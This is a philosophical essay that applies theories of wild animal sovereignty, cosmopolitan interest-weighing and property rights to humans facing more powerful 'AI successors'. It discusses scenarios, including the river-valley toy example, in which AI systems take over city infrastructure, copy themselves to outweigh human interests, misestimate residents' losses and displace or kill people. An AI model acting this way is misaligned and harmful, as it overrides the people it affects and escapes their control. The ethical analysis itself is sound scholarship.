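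Among the options Chesterman lists is for states to legislate that only humans and their institutions can be legal persons. Such a law might be sensible for now, but it would protect humans only while humans write the laws. AI successors could later pass a similar law that reserves legal personhood for themselves. Chesterman is aware of this danger and says the question may eventually change from whether humans recognise AI under law to whether AI systems will recognise humans.

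Kymlicka's approach has its own weakness when the stronger party is an AI. Humans can see something like their own fear in a frightened gibbon. An AI without a body or feelings might have no comparable way to understand why suffering matters. The approach could still be right, but it could be less persuasive to the AI that humans need to persuade.

Anyone who relies on premise 3 against AI successors also has to give up the image of humans as separate and superior. Kymlicka (2024), in *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, suggests that people may never properly value animals and nature unless they change how they think about humanity, because many writers connect this image with the exploitation of nature. Anyone who gives it up to defend humans against AI successors would find it hard to justify clearing the gibbon's forest in the meantime. Many people who like the conclusion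 of the transferred argument would probably not accept these consequences.

### Whether AI successors could owe anyone anything

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because Donaldson and Kymlicka did not need it. In their theory the stronger party is humans, who can obviously have duties. But a flood that destroys a village does not wrong anybody, and AI successors that pursued their goals without any grasp of what others could claim against them might be more like a flood than like colonists. Grandjean doubts whether animals can answer for what they do. When the argument is transferred to AI, that doubt applies to the stronger party.

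Chesterman would not treat a machine as a person in its own right until it demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts as it does. He thinks today's AI systems clearly do not meet this standard. If AI successors also failed to meet it, the duties in the conclusion would fall on the companies and governments that built and ran them. The sovereignty model would then work as a rule between humans, under which a company, for instance, may not let its systems build on a community's land without permission.

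If AI successors could have duties, it would still be uncertain which ones they would accept. Mathias Risse, whose proposal about under-used land was discussed earlier, has also written about this. *Moral Status and Political Membership* (Risse 2023) distinguishes a "slow and relatively harmonious" integration of AI into human life from a "fast and radical" one. In the slow scenario, humans have time to consider what status to give machines. Risse asks whether taking part in politics requires some mental capacity beyond intelligence and self-consciousness, and looks for an answer in what people can appropriately say about animals. He uses animals to test who can take part in politics, whereas Donaldson and Kymlicka use them to test who can hold territory.

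In the fast scenario, an intelligence explosion produces superintelligences, and the moral status they might acknowledge in humans becomes important. Risse thinks that philosophy has left people dramatically unprepared for this. He discusses the physicist Max Tegmark's political scenarios for the aftermath and adds one in which humans and superintelligences share a political life based on public reason. Public reason is the idea that people who disagree should justify political decisions to each other on grounds that all of them could accept. This would demand a lot of superintelligences, because they might have excellent reasons that no human could follow and could not rely on them. It would also make humans and AIs members of the same political community, so humans would have the claims of fellow members rather than those of neighbours.

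### Neighbours, residents or members

An AI that accepted everything so far could still deny that humans are sovereign. Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) said in a lecture at Oxford that the debate about animals had focused almost exclusively on their moral status for forty years, and that they wanted to move beyond that focus. In their theory, sovereignty depends on a group's relationship to the stronger society, so humans would qualify on the same terms as wolves only if they lived apart from AI successors and looked after themselves.

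A few human communities would easily meet this condition. The Sentinelese live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, where they hunt, fish and gather their own food, and they have repeatedly driven off visitors. India claims the island but forbids outsiders to land there. If AI successors came to dominate the region, the Sentinelese would not depend on them and would very likely avoid them. Their way of life could hardly survive a move to the mainland. On the sovereignty model, AI successors would have to stay off the island, however productively they could use it. This would hold even though the Sentinelese have signed no treaties and have no navy.

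AI successors would violate Sentinelese sovereignty through spillover if they heated the sea until the fish died, even if they never landed on the island. Wild animals face the same problem. Bailey reports that Donaldson and Kymlicka reject the idea that humans can do their duty to wild animals just by marking out no-go zones, and she cites a Wildlife Conservation Society estimate that humans directly influence 83% of the planet.

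Most humans do not live like this. Suppose that in the future, AI systems run the water plant, the power grid and the hospitals in Windsor, Ontario, and the farms that supply the city. AI successors own most of the buildings and do most of the paid work. The residents still elect a mayor, but she cannot check the systems' plans, and nobody alive has ever operated the water plant.

The residents would not count as wild. On Bailey's summary, wild animals by definition don't depend on humans for their basic needs, and Windsor would run out of clean water within days if the AI systems stopped work. The residents might look more like raccoons, which live in cities because the cities suit them. As denizens, they could stay in Windsor and nobody would be allowed to kill them, but AI successors would owe them little help, which seems too little. Kymlicka would leave a sparrow to the hawks because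 protecting her would take away too much of her liberty. A working hospital takes away very little of the residents' liberty, so that reason could not justify closing it.

Citizenship, which Donaldson and Kymlicka give to domesticated animals, is a better fit than sovereignty. They say that a public health scheme can include dogs because dogs can flourish in a mixed society and learn its norms, while including wolves would mean trapping and caging them. By this test the residents of Windsor are more like dogs, because they already live in the mixed society and could benefit from its hospitals without being trapped or caged.

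Bailey lists Donaldson and Kymlicka's three functions of citizenship. A citizen has a right to live in the country, her interests count when the government determines the public good, and she can take part in making the laws. AI successors could grant the residents of Windsor the first two without giving up any power. The third would be much harder to secure, even though the residents can speak and vote. Just as a dog needs a human who knows him well to interpret what he wants, the residents might need AI systems to explain the choices before them and turn their wishes into workable plans. They would then be voting on options that the AI systems had selected and described.

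Donaldson and Kymlicka's distinction between micro and macro agency helps to judge such an arrangement. As Bailey explains, micro agency is choice within a relationship, and macro agency is choice about whether to have the relationship and on what terms. Donaldson and Kymlicka worry that people point to a farm animal's small choices to excuse a way of life that the animal never chose. A resident of Windsor who can choose between forty meal plans and six hospitals has plenty of micro agency. She has macro agency only if she could also live in a tolerable town that humans run.

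So citizenship in an AI-run city could provide excellent services and still leave humans with less than the Sentinelese would have, because humans would not make the city's main decisions and would have no territory from which they could exclude anyone. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose roughly this status for cows. It would be a huge improvement on how cows live now, but most human nations would consider it a defeat.

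### Dependence and the right to govern

Still, in human politics, dependence is not normally a reason to end a people's sovereignty. Many countries import most of their food, and some rely on foreign companies to run their ports or power stations. Colonies often depended on imperial engineers and officials when they became independent, and few people now think this gave the empire a right to stay. By this standard, an AI that ran Windsor's water plant would not gain sovereignty over Windsor.

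In their reply to Horta, Donaldson and Kymlicka also condemn treating individuals as dependent in matters where they could act for themselves, and inducing dependency, as humans did when they domesticated animals. If AI successors deliberately made Windsor unable to run its own water plant, they could hardly use that as proof that the residents were unfit to govern.

Domesticated animals do not regain sovereignty on this account, however. Donaldson and Kymlicka want cows to have more freedom and more chances to learn to live without humans, but as citizens. One explanation is that breeding changed cows' bodies and behaviour over many generations, so they cannot simply go back to being wild oxen. Humans in Windsor would be different because their children could still learn to run a water plant. This suggests treating them as a people under foreign administration who are entitled to take back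 their government, rather than as a domesticated species.

This is probably the right answer for Windsor, but it comes from the history of colonies, not from the work on wild animals. The animal categories fit the Sentinelese well and the residents of a modern city badly, because in animals, depending on humans and living in human society usually go together. For most humans, then, the work on wild animals mainly contributes premise 3, that a community doesn't lose its claim by being less capable. The reasons for returning power to a dependent city have to come from elsewhere, and may rest partly on human political agency.

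Consent complicates the case further. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat the fact that wild animals mostly avoid humans and resist captivity as evidence of what the animals want. Raccoons, however, come to cities on their own. If most people moved to AI-run cities because life there was better, the same reasoning would suggest that they wanted the arrangement. One could object that their grandchildren never chose it, or that the alternatives had become miserable. But if good alternatives remained and people kept leaving them, it would be hard to call the result colonisation.

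### AIs from inside human societies

A border offers humans no protection from AI systems that are already on both sides of it. European colonists had to cross an ocean to reach the Americas, and bulldozers have to drive into a forest to destroy it. But human companies build AI systems, which run on computers in human territory under the laws of human states.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory could also give AI successors a claim on the territory. On their view, domesticated animals are members of society because humans brought them into it to serve human purposes, and humans are now bringing in AI systems for the same reason. If some of these systems turned out to be sentient, this argument would seem to make them fellow citizens, which would make it awkward to treat them as foreign invaders.

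This depends on a large assumption. Chesterman says that no AI system today shows evidence of consciousness. He calls Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to the humanoid robot Sophia a publicity stunt, and describes Sophia as essentially a sophisticated chatbot with a silicone face. But he adds that the law should not rule out recognising a machine that showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. The AI successors that most threaten human territory might well have the best case for belonging there.

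AI successors would come from inside human society, but that does not remove every objection to their rule. Indigenous peoples in Canada did not lose their claims when the grandchildren of European settlers were born there. A group can come under alien rule by people who have lived next door all their lives. The settlers' grandchildren acquired claims too, since no one could fairly expel them from the only home they had. If AI successors were sentient, humans could perhaps demand self-government on their own land, but it would be much harder to justify demanding that the AIs leave.

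### Humans who change

Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves limit the theory in their 2013 reply. They mention the hope of some "post-humanists" that people will one day live enormously longer, or even become immortal by downloading their minds into computers. They answer that a theory of justice has to accept certain facts about the beings it covers, including that humans have bodies and die. If humans become post-human, they say, we will need a new theory of justice for the beings we have become.

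The passage is about what humans might become and is not a verdict on AI, but it does restrict premise 1. A person whose mind ran on a computer would need electricity and somewhere to put the computer, but not the prairie or a river with fish in it. Almost any place would do, so her claim to a particular territory would be weaker than a farmer's, and much weaker than a swift fox's.

The passage applies less clearly when only the stronger party has changed. Humans who kept their bodies would still eat, age and depend on places, so the theory would seem to cover them as well as it does now. A critic could reply that the theory was written for a stronger party that also has a body and dies, and that a duty to leave others alone may look different to a being that could easily keep them alive for centuries.

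If only half of Windsor's residents moved their minds into computers, those who kept their bodies would still have a claim to the riverbank under the 2013 theory. The uploaded residents would need the same power stations as the AIs, and might side with the AIs over where to build the next one.

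## The view that interests should be weighed without territorial rights

Applied to humans and AI, the sovereignty argument assumes that a community may keep others off its land. Cosmopolitans deny this, including some who defend animals as firmly as Donaldson and Kymlicka do. In *Cosmozoopolis*, Cochrane (2013) argues that what humans owe an animal depends mainly on its capacities and the interests they give it, and much less on the group it belongs to. On this view humans could still have strong claims against AI successors, but each person would hold them as an individual, and someone would have to weigh her interests against those of the AIs.

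### Cochrane's case for universal rights

Cochrane begins with the common objection that theories giving citizens far more rights than foreigners tend to deny foreigners things they are entitled to. He thinks that Donaldson and Kymlicka make this mistake about wild animals, and that every sentient animal should have the three citizenship rights they give to domesticated ones.

He points out that lawmakers already affect wild animals when they allow people to burn coal or build on wilderness. Politicians are also more likely to forget animals they never see, so wild animals need human representatives at least as much as dogs do. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that their theory already includes such representation.

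The two sides differ more over the right to live somewhere. Cochrane argues that a backyard chicken has a right to live among humans because she does better there than in the wild. Her right rests on an interest in a safe and secure environment, and wild animals share that interest. He concludes that all sentient animals have a right to "safe and secure residency", whether they need a house or a forest. Humans would then have to protect the hogfish's reef because the fish depend on it, whether or not the fish are sovereign.

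Cochrane describes universal rights as abstract and prima facie. A right is abstract if someone still has to work out what it requires in a particular case, and prima facie if other interests can defeat it. A wild deer's right to health might require humans to put medicine in its waterhole if this would be cheap and have no harmful side effects. It would probably not require them to trap the whole herd for yearly check-ups.

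He even suggests that wild animals may have a stronger claim to public health spending than many pets, because pets have owners who should pay for their care. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that children have parents, but nobody proposes moving children's health care budget to wild animals. They think children and dogs both have a right to treatment because they are members of society, whoever pays for it.

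Cochrane also doubts that everyone in a community has an interest in keeping it as it is. A diseased gazelle might be better off if the savanna changed. It would run from a vet, but individuals can be wrong about what is good for them. Likewise, a girl whose village won't let her go to school may have little interest in preserving its way of life, and a right that belongs to the village could protect the people who keep her at home.

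In his 2018 book *Sentientist Politics*, Cochrane proposes institutions to match this theory. Human trustees would represent animals in legislatures, and overlapping political units, from local to transnational, would give a say to roughly everyone a decision affects. People could move freely across borders, but he argues that this freedom would not entitle them to seize and destroy the places where animals live. He also argues that animals can have rights concerning their land without sovereignty.

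If sentient AI successors existed, Cochrane's view would naturally extend to representing them too. Humans and AIs would then decide together who could use a river valley, and neither could simply tell the other to keep out. Cochrane does not propose this, but it follows fairly directly from giving equal consideration to all sentient beings.

### Whether the weaker party needs self-rule

Ladwig's *Animal Rights* (2015), another interest-based critique, uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of rights. Someone has a right when some aspect of her well-being is important enough to put others under a duty to her. A being's rights therefore depend on its interests. Ladwig thinks sentient animals have interests in avoiding pain, staying alive, moving around and, if they are social, living with others, but not in autonomy or self-respect.

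For Ladwig, an autonomous person can defend what she wants when others object, and can change her mind because of the reasons they give. His test is whether it makes sense to blame her for getting something wrong, and it makes no sense to blame a lion. He concludes that keeping an animal under human control wrongs it only if its life goes worse as a result. Being ruled by others wrongs a competent human even when they rule kindly.

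The paper is about citizenship for domesticated animals, but Ladwig objects more generally to transferring political concepts from humans to animals. If his reasoning is right, wild animals could have a claim to their habitat but no claim to govern it.

Ladwig's view is more favourable to humans, because they have the interests that he thinks animals lack. It would explain what is wrong with an AI administration that gave the residents of Windsor excellent hospitals but ignored their votes. But the explanation relies on an ability that wolves don't have, and Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument was attractive to humans partly because it did not depend on ability. Donaldson and Kymlicka would also not accept Ladwig's account of self-rule. In *Doing Politics with Animals*, Meijer introduces an interview with Donaldson by describing the pair's idea of politics as "embodied and situated", which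 can include animals that cannot argue about their reasons.

The legal philosopher William Edmundson accepts that animals need rights, not just laws that happen to benefit them. People owe duties to a right-holder, and a proxy can claim those duties on her behalf. But in *Do Animals Need Citizenship?*, he writes that wild animals in a legally protected nature park would gain nothing from sovereignty over the same area "but the honorific of being sovereign". The example of a strict reserve on the Belize reef raised the same doubt.

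Edmundson also thinks that sovereignty could leave animals worse off. Humans who manage a park have duties to care for it that they would not have towards a foreign country. If wild animals are foreigners, human nations may also shut them out and leave them to look after themselves. Polar bears need almost the opposite, because they will die out unless they find somewhere else to live, probably on another species' territory. People learned of this danger only because researchers went into the Arctic uninvited.

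Humans who asked AI successors to treat them as a foreign country might have similar regrets. If the sea flooded much of Bangladesh, its people would need land elsewhere, and AI successors that owned the higher land could refuse them entry on the grounds that countries may control their borders. The risk is real but probably smaller than Edmundson suggests. Donaldson and Kymlicka's version of sovereignty includes compensation for harm and humanitarian aid after disasters, so AI successors that had caused the flooding would owe the displaced people both.

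### What colonisation shows about weighing

Donaldson and Kymlicka reply to the cosmopolitans mainly with the history of European colonization in the Americas. Europeans had real interests in moving there, and many of those who went were poor. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that once decision-makers weighed these interests against the inhabitants', the inhabitants could easily lose. The Europeans were growing in number, were better armed, and thought little of the ways of life they were disrupting. A right to place would have settled the matter without any weighing of interests.

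Colonisers sometimes argued this way. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria rejected many of the usual justifications for Spanish rule in the Americas, but he held in 1539 that Spaniards had a right to travel and live there if they did no harm, and that they could go to war if the inhabitants persistently refused them. Donaldson and Kymlicka call terrestrial cosmopolitanism "suspiciously convenient" for humans now, as it was for seafaring Europeans then. They also think it is a bad bargain for wild animals, which would gain a right to roam that most of them cannot use and lose the right to keep humans out.

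Edmundson finds it hard to believe that Pizarro justified the conquest of Peru by appealing to free movement. He suggests, following the political theorist Lea Ypi, that colonialism was wrong because it denied the colonised people equal political participation. A cosmopolitan could then condemn colonialism without believing in territorial rights.

This explanation seems incomplete. The United States made all Native Americans born within its borders citizens in 1924, but this did not return their land. If it had given them the vote a century earlier, Congress could still have taken the land, because settlers would soon have had far more votes. Equal participation protects a minority's land only if the majority chooses to respect their claim to it. AI successors could outnumber humans by much more than settlers outnumbered Native Americans.

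Donaldson and Kymlicka are not entirely fair to Cochrane. They criticise him for defending a right to unlimited mobility, but in the 2013 paper he mainly defends a right to a safe home. They also say that he would respect wild animals' interests only when doing so was not "particularly onerous" for humans. Cochrane uses that phrase about the burden of treating sick animals, not about leaving their habitat alone. All three would oppose draining a marsh to build a car park.

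Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that everyone's interests matter, and they call their own position rooted cosmopolitanism. They disagree with Cochrane about whether outsiders' interests, if large enough, could justify taking a community's territory.

### How digital minds could have stronger claims than humans

When humans compete with other humans for land, there is a limit to how badly weighing their interests can go for the occupants. A settler who takes a farm usually gains about as much as the farmer loses, since both have human needs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask what would happen if some claimants were digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. They assume that such minds could be conscious if built in the right way.

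The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar possibility to criticise utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think the term is insulting and use "super-beneficiaries" instead. They also discuss super-patients, whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests because of their higher moral status. Many philosophers deny that anything could have a higher moral status than humans, so the chapter mostly relies on super-beneficiaries.

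It describes nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some of these do not require the minds to be very different from human ones:

- Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow within a few years by an amount that would take humans centuries.
- A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could support one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year.
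- Computer components switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire. A fast enough mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

Other ways depend on how people design digital minds. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasure, but a digital mind could lack them. It might also feel pleasure more intensely than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom think evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having young, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could create a mind whose pleasures were as strong as the worst human agony.

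If welfare means getting what one wants, a digital mind could have wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Designers might also give it very strong wants, although there is no agreed way to compare how strong different individuals' wants are. If welfare also depends on things like knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have far more of them than any human.

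The last way concerns the size of minds. If welfare increases faster than resource use as minds get bigger, the best use of resources would be a few giant minds. If it increases more slowly, the best use would be huge numbers of tiny ones. It would be a surprising coincidence if human minds were the ideal size.

Some of these possibilities are doubtful. For example, the mind that is satisfied by fourteen stars may lead some readers to conclude that welfare is not just getting what one wants. But Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the nine to work, and copying and speed rely on few assumptions beyond consciousness. That is still a large assumption, because if digital minds felt nothing and had no interests of their own, they would have no welfare to weigh.

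### A toy example: displacing 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people live in a river valley, and AI successors want to replace their town with a data centre that would run 10 million digital minds. Each resident would lose 100 units of welfare by moving, and each digital mind would gain one unit from the new data centre. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure welfare so precisely.

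The residents would lose 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 units in total, and the digital minds would gain 10,000,000 × 1 = 10,000,000. Someone who simply adds up welfare would favour moving the residents. The answer depends on how many digital minds there are:

| Digital minds | Their total gain | Residents' total loss | Simple addition favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Leaving the town alone |
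| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Displacing the residents |

A sovereign right would block the data centre in every row, and would still block it if there were ten billion digital minds.

One side can also change the number of newcomers. Colonial governments had to persuade settlers to emigrate, whereas an AI that fell short of the threshold by 200,000 minds could make 200,000 more copies, perhaps in an afternoon. The AI might also be the one estimating the residents' losses. With 10 million digital minds, simple addition would favour the town only if an honest observer found that each resident loses more than 1,000 units, ten times the AI's estimate.

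Interests can be weighed without adding them up. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one person's death, and they might say here that no digital mind gains nearly as much as each resident loses. If they compared individuals one at a time, they would leave the town alone however many digital minds there were, without appealing to territory.

This defence fails if each digital mind has more at stake than each resident. Suppose the minds run very fast and would each gain 500 units. Comparing individuals would then favour the minds, and so would simple addition once there were more than 2,000 of them, far fewer than the number of residents. A commentary on the chapter, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for blurring the distinction between one being that outweighs a human and many that do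 so together. The criticism is partly fair, since they define a super-beneficiary as an individual and then begin their list with population growth. The distinction determines whether the residents would need a territorial right.

### The reply on behalf of weighing

A territorial right that holds however many newcomers there are could be very unjust to them. If the 10 million digital minds could run only in the valley and would otherwise be deleted, the choice would be between 10 million deaths and 10,000 removals. The minds would not have chosen to exist, and it seems harsh to tell them that their number makes no difference. Newcomers with nowhere else to go are a problem for any theory of territory. Edmundson adds that on Donaldson and Kymlicka's own account, a group's right to its territory can be defeated. So an absolute right to the valley might be stricter than the theory it comes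 from.

Cochrane need not accept the simple addition either. He rejects utilitarianism, and on his theory each resident already has a right to a safe and secure home, which a slightly larger total on the other side would presumably not override. But he gives no formula for when that right would be overridden, so the residents could not know in advance how many digital minds it would take to override it.

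Someone who weighs interests could also support a firm rule against displacement. Strong parties judge their own cases badly, and digital minds can multiply until their combined interests outweigh everyone else's, so a rule that courts almost never set aside might protect interests better than weighing them again in each dispute. In practice this could come close to sovereignty. Donaldson and Kymlicka could object that if the rule is justified by its results, anyone who thinks the results have changed has a reason to abandon it. This objection has some force, but a defender of the rule can reply that people also abandon rights when they become inconvenient.

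Shulman and Bostrom themselves do not recommend maximising welfare at human expense. They compare three policies:

- **Policy A** gives all resources to humans.
- **Policy B** gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- **Policy C** gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it might be at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be an enormous amount. Since people disagree about ethics and could be mistaken, Shulman and Bostrom think it makes sense to aim for the third option.

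This agreement would be harder to keep once digital minds were in the majority. An equal universal basic income could fall below what a human needs to survive, and digital voters could change the property laws. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on copying, which they test by asking what would be fair for humans in similar situations. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration births or require parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could clone themselves before an election, each might have to share one vote with their clones. A similar rule for the valley could require anyone who creates digital minds to provide for them first, so that nobody could create a need for land and then use it to argue for taking some.

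Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the agreement. They recognise that designing someone's wishes to secure her consent may be objectionable, as it would be if parents genetically engineered their children to be obedient. They answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild wish to respect humans need not conflict with its other preferences.

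They are cautious about using a simple preference for humans to justify human privileges. Most states already spend more on their own citizens than on needier foreigners, but people have used similar reasoning to defend racial supremacy. An appeal to social ties might not help, since a person could have closer ties to an AI assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

Policy C guarantees humans a share of resources, but not any particular place. The residents of the valley could be very rich under it and still have to leave. Shulman and Bostrom do suggest that digital minds could preserve existing human property rights, which would protect a house for as long as its owner wanted to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom defend such arrangements by comparing humans to other minorities that societies protect at some expense, including the elderly, the British Royal Family and white rhinos,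 most of which live on reserves and private ranches in southern Africa, within boundaries that humans drew.

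## Other grounds for a claim to land: property, habitat, occupancy and self-rule

To stay in their homes, the people of the river valley would need a claim to the valley itself, not just to a share of resources. Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument about wild animals is one basis for such a claim, and philosophers have defended several others. People might have a claim to land because they worked it, need it, have built their lives on it, or govern it together. If one of these reasons is good enough, humans could defend their land against AI successors without comparing themselves to wild animals. Philosophers developed these theories to address humans or animals, so applying them to AI is a reconstruction in every case.

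### Working the land

Locke thought that a man who gathers acorns in a wood owns them, because he has mixed his labour with them. The philosopher James Rachels pointed out that squirrels do the same. Milburn (2017), in *Nonhuman animals as property holders*, asks whether anyone who accepts Locke's theory can consistently deny property to animals. He doesn't endorse the theory, and he admits that Locke would have hated the conclusion.

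On Milburn's version, a worker gains property if she has some authority over herself, chooses to work, and works on something that nobody owns yet. Beavers seem to choose, since they repair unusual damage to their dams in ways that suggest they have some picture of the finished structure. Ants probably don't, so they would own nothing. The philosopher John Hadley, who has done the most to develop the idea of animal property, objects that work creates a claim partly because it is a sacrifice, and that a beaver may have nothing it would rather be doing. Milburn replies that a whittler may be so absorbed in carving a flute that she doesn't notice she is cold and hungry, and that the flute is still hers even though she enjoyed making it.

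Humans easily meet these conditions. AI systems would have little trouble choosing, but today they have no legal authority over themselves. Milburn says that if Smith owned Jones as a slave, Jones's work would create property for Smith. Locke likewise counted the work of his horse and his servant as his own. As long as companies own AI systems, then, whatever the systems build belongs to the companies. AI successors would acquire land in their own right only once nobody owned them.

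Locke's limits on acquiring property would stop a more capable AI from taking a farm by farming it better. Milburn thinks that someone who builds with someone else's property probably gains no property right by doing so.

The right also protects against the kind of weighing that worried Donaldson and Kymlicka. Milburn imagines a crow that collects pebbles and litter, which ornithologists would love to have. The crow's interest in the collection may be weak and short-lived, so if rights depend only on interests, the ornithologists could perhaps take it. On the labour theory, the pebbles belong to the crow until she discards them, except in extreme circumstances. Similarly, a super-beneficiary that would enjoy a family's house more than the family does would have no better claim to it than the ornithologists have to the pebbles.

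But the theory covers very little land. Rabbits would own their warren but not the field where they graze, and moles would gain more than whales. Milburn accepts this, and notes that the theory treats people the same way, since farmers who work the land gain more than foragers who take from it. So the Sentinelese would keep their huts and canoes but perhaps not the forest where they hunt. Few people have ever farmed or built on most of Canada's boreal forest, though Indigenous peoples have hunted there for thousands of years. A strict Lockean would have to let AI successors claim that land by being the first to work it, and they could copy themselves to do the work quickly.

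Kianpour's *Cetacean Property* offers an alternative inspired by Hegel, on which dolphins own their ocean habitats. This would help animals that use a place without altering it much. Milburn agrees with Donaldson and Kymlicka that labour property doesn't secure everything animals need, so he suggests combining it with other protections. Property rights also protect an owner only as far as the stronger party's courts recognise them, as *Johnson v. M'Intosh* showed.

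### Needing the land

Hadley rejects the labour theory as a basis for animal property and starts from need. According to Milburn (2017), in *John Hadley*, a review of Hadley's book *Animal Property Rights*, Hadley argues that the law lets people own things in which they have only a trivial interest. A wild animal's interest in using its territory to feed itself and its young is at least as important, so he thinks it should also be enough for property.

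Any animal that meets its basic needs from a territory would qualify, including humans. AI successors might qualify if they were sentient and would suffer or die without a particular site and its power supply. If they felt nothing, it is hard to see what needs they would have in the relevant sense.

Under Hadley's proposal, animals' own territorial behaviour fixes the boundaries of their property, and a human guardian speaks for them. A developer who wanted to build on a field that animals used would have to negotiate with their guardian and might have to make provision for them, but could often still build. The animals and the developer could own the same field. Bradshaw (2018) proposes something similar for American law, in what she describes as the first article by a legal scholar to consider property rights for animals. Trustees would represent the animals, and she would draw the boundaries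 around whole ecosystems instead of individual territories.

The proposal alarmed some farmers. Milburn's encyclopedia entry *Animal property rights* (2020) quotes the president of the South Australian Farmers Federation as saying it would "give animals more rights than humans". That claim is hard to reconcile with the scheme, which lets farmers keep their land and often still develop it. Milburn doubts that the scheme creates property at all. A walker with a right of way across a field doesn't own the field, and people are free to use air and sunlight without owning them.

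Hadley's right would require AI successors to meet the guardian of the people of the valley, listen to objections, and perhaps build the people a better town upstream. The successors could then go ahead with the data centre, because the right obliges them to take the people's needs into account but doesn't give the people a veto.

Giving animals property but no right to life also leaves a loophole, because a developer's cheapest course is then to kill them. As Milburn says of Hadley's theory, rabbits that have all been shot have no interest in using their land. Hadley answers that this objection assumes bad faith, and Bradshaw that it shows the need for further laws. Hadley's answer might satisfy people choosing a land policy for South Australia, but it offers little reassurance to humans who don't know whether AI successors would act in good faith. An inviolable right to life would close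 the loophole for killing, but it wouldn't help a population that shrinks because its members have fewer children.

The political theorist Steve Cooke builds the right to life into the argument. As Milburn sets it out, Cooke reasons roughly like this:

1. Some animals cannot survive without their territory.
2. Their interest in living is strong enough to give humans a duty not to kill them.
3. An interest that strong also gives humans a duty not to take away what they need to live.
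4. Other animals could survive elsewhere but need their territory to live well, and this interest is strong enough to protect too.
5. So both kinds of animal have a right to their territory.

Cooke thinks the law should protect this habitat right as property. If property rights fail to protect the animals, he would let them secede and become sovereign.

Most humans fall under step 4, because a family from the valley could survive in Windsor. This makes their claim easier to defeat than a hogfish's. If they have a right to the valley only because they need it to live well, AI successors who could give them an equally good life elsewhere could say that they no longer needed it. A human developer usually can't honestly offer this, but a much more capable AI might be able to. Its greater ability doesn't outweigh a habitat right, but it may remove the need the right depends on. The AI might even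 be able to do this for the hogfish by building it a new reef.

Cooke's sequence also suits animals better than humans. Wild animals start with no legal rights over land, so they would gain from property rights and could seek sovereignty if those failed. Human nations already have sovereignty. They would be foolish to exchange it for property rights on the understanding that they could secede if those rights failed, because secession would probably require the consent of the party that had broken its promise.

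### Jurisdiction without a sovereign

Some people who think animals have authority over land don't want to call it sovereignty. Papadopoulos (2022) begins *Indigenizing wild animal sovereignty* with a turtle he met halfway across a road and carried back to the side she had come from. He later reflected that turtles there live in the lake and nest on higher ground, so he had probably made her cross the road again. He thinks the road cuts through land the turtles have jurisdiction over.

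But wild animals have no sovereigns, so humans would do all the work of sovereignty for them, such as making agreements and enforcing borders. Papadopoulos also cites the Mohawk political theorist Taiaiake Alfred, who argues that sovereignty is a Western idea of power backed by force. Alfred thinks that because Indigenous peoples can never match the state's force, seeking sovereignty keeps them dependent on the state. A similar worry applies to humans who hope to hold a border against AI successors.

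Papadopoulos instead draws on Grounded Authority, the scholar Shiri Pasternak's account of how the Algonquins of Barriere Lake, in Quebec, understand jurisdiction. A chief's authority rests partly on knowing the land and on the relationships that let people live from it without exhausting it. Wild animals know the land too. The Algonquins have watched beavers use yellow pond lilies for their lungs and bears use aspen as a spring tonic. Papadopoulos concludes that animal communities can have the same kind of authority if they leave enough for others.

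The elk of Yellowstone are an obvious difficulty, because before humans reintroduced wolves, they multiplied until they were stripping the park of vegetation. Papadopoulos replies that no individual elk has to intend to leave enough for others, because what counts is how the whole community behaves and how others respond to it. He thinks the damage in this case may have justified bringing back the wolves.

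Some human communities would do well by this standard, and most industrial societies would do badly. AI successors might qualify even if they had no feelings, because the standard gives little weight to intentions and none to intelligence. An AI community that drew a little water from the river and left the valley otherwise intact might have jurisdiction there, provided a machine can count as receiving what Papadopoulos calls the gifts of the land, but one that dammed the river and covered the fields with solar panels would not.

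Unlike sovereignty, this jurisdiction doesn't include a right to keep others out. The people of the valley could insist that AI successors leave them enough, but couldn't exclude them from the valley.

Papadopoulos's account has a more serious problem as a way to protect humans. In the Indigenous traditions he draws on, a hunter can kill a moose and still respect the Moose, meaning the community of moose with whom his people have a relationship. A community of martens tolerates hunting if it continues to flourish. Papadopoulos denies that humans may treat each other this way, because relationships between human communities are closer and demand more. But AI successors might not be close to humans at all. They could kill a few people each year and claim to respect the town because it was still growing. To rule this out, humans would have to add an inviolable right for each individual, as Donaldson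 and Kymlicka do for animals.

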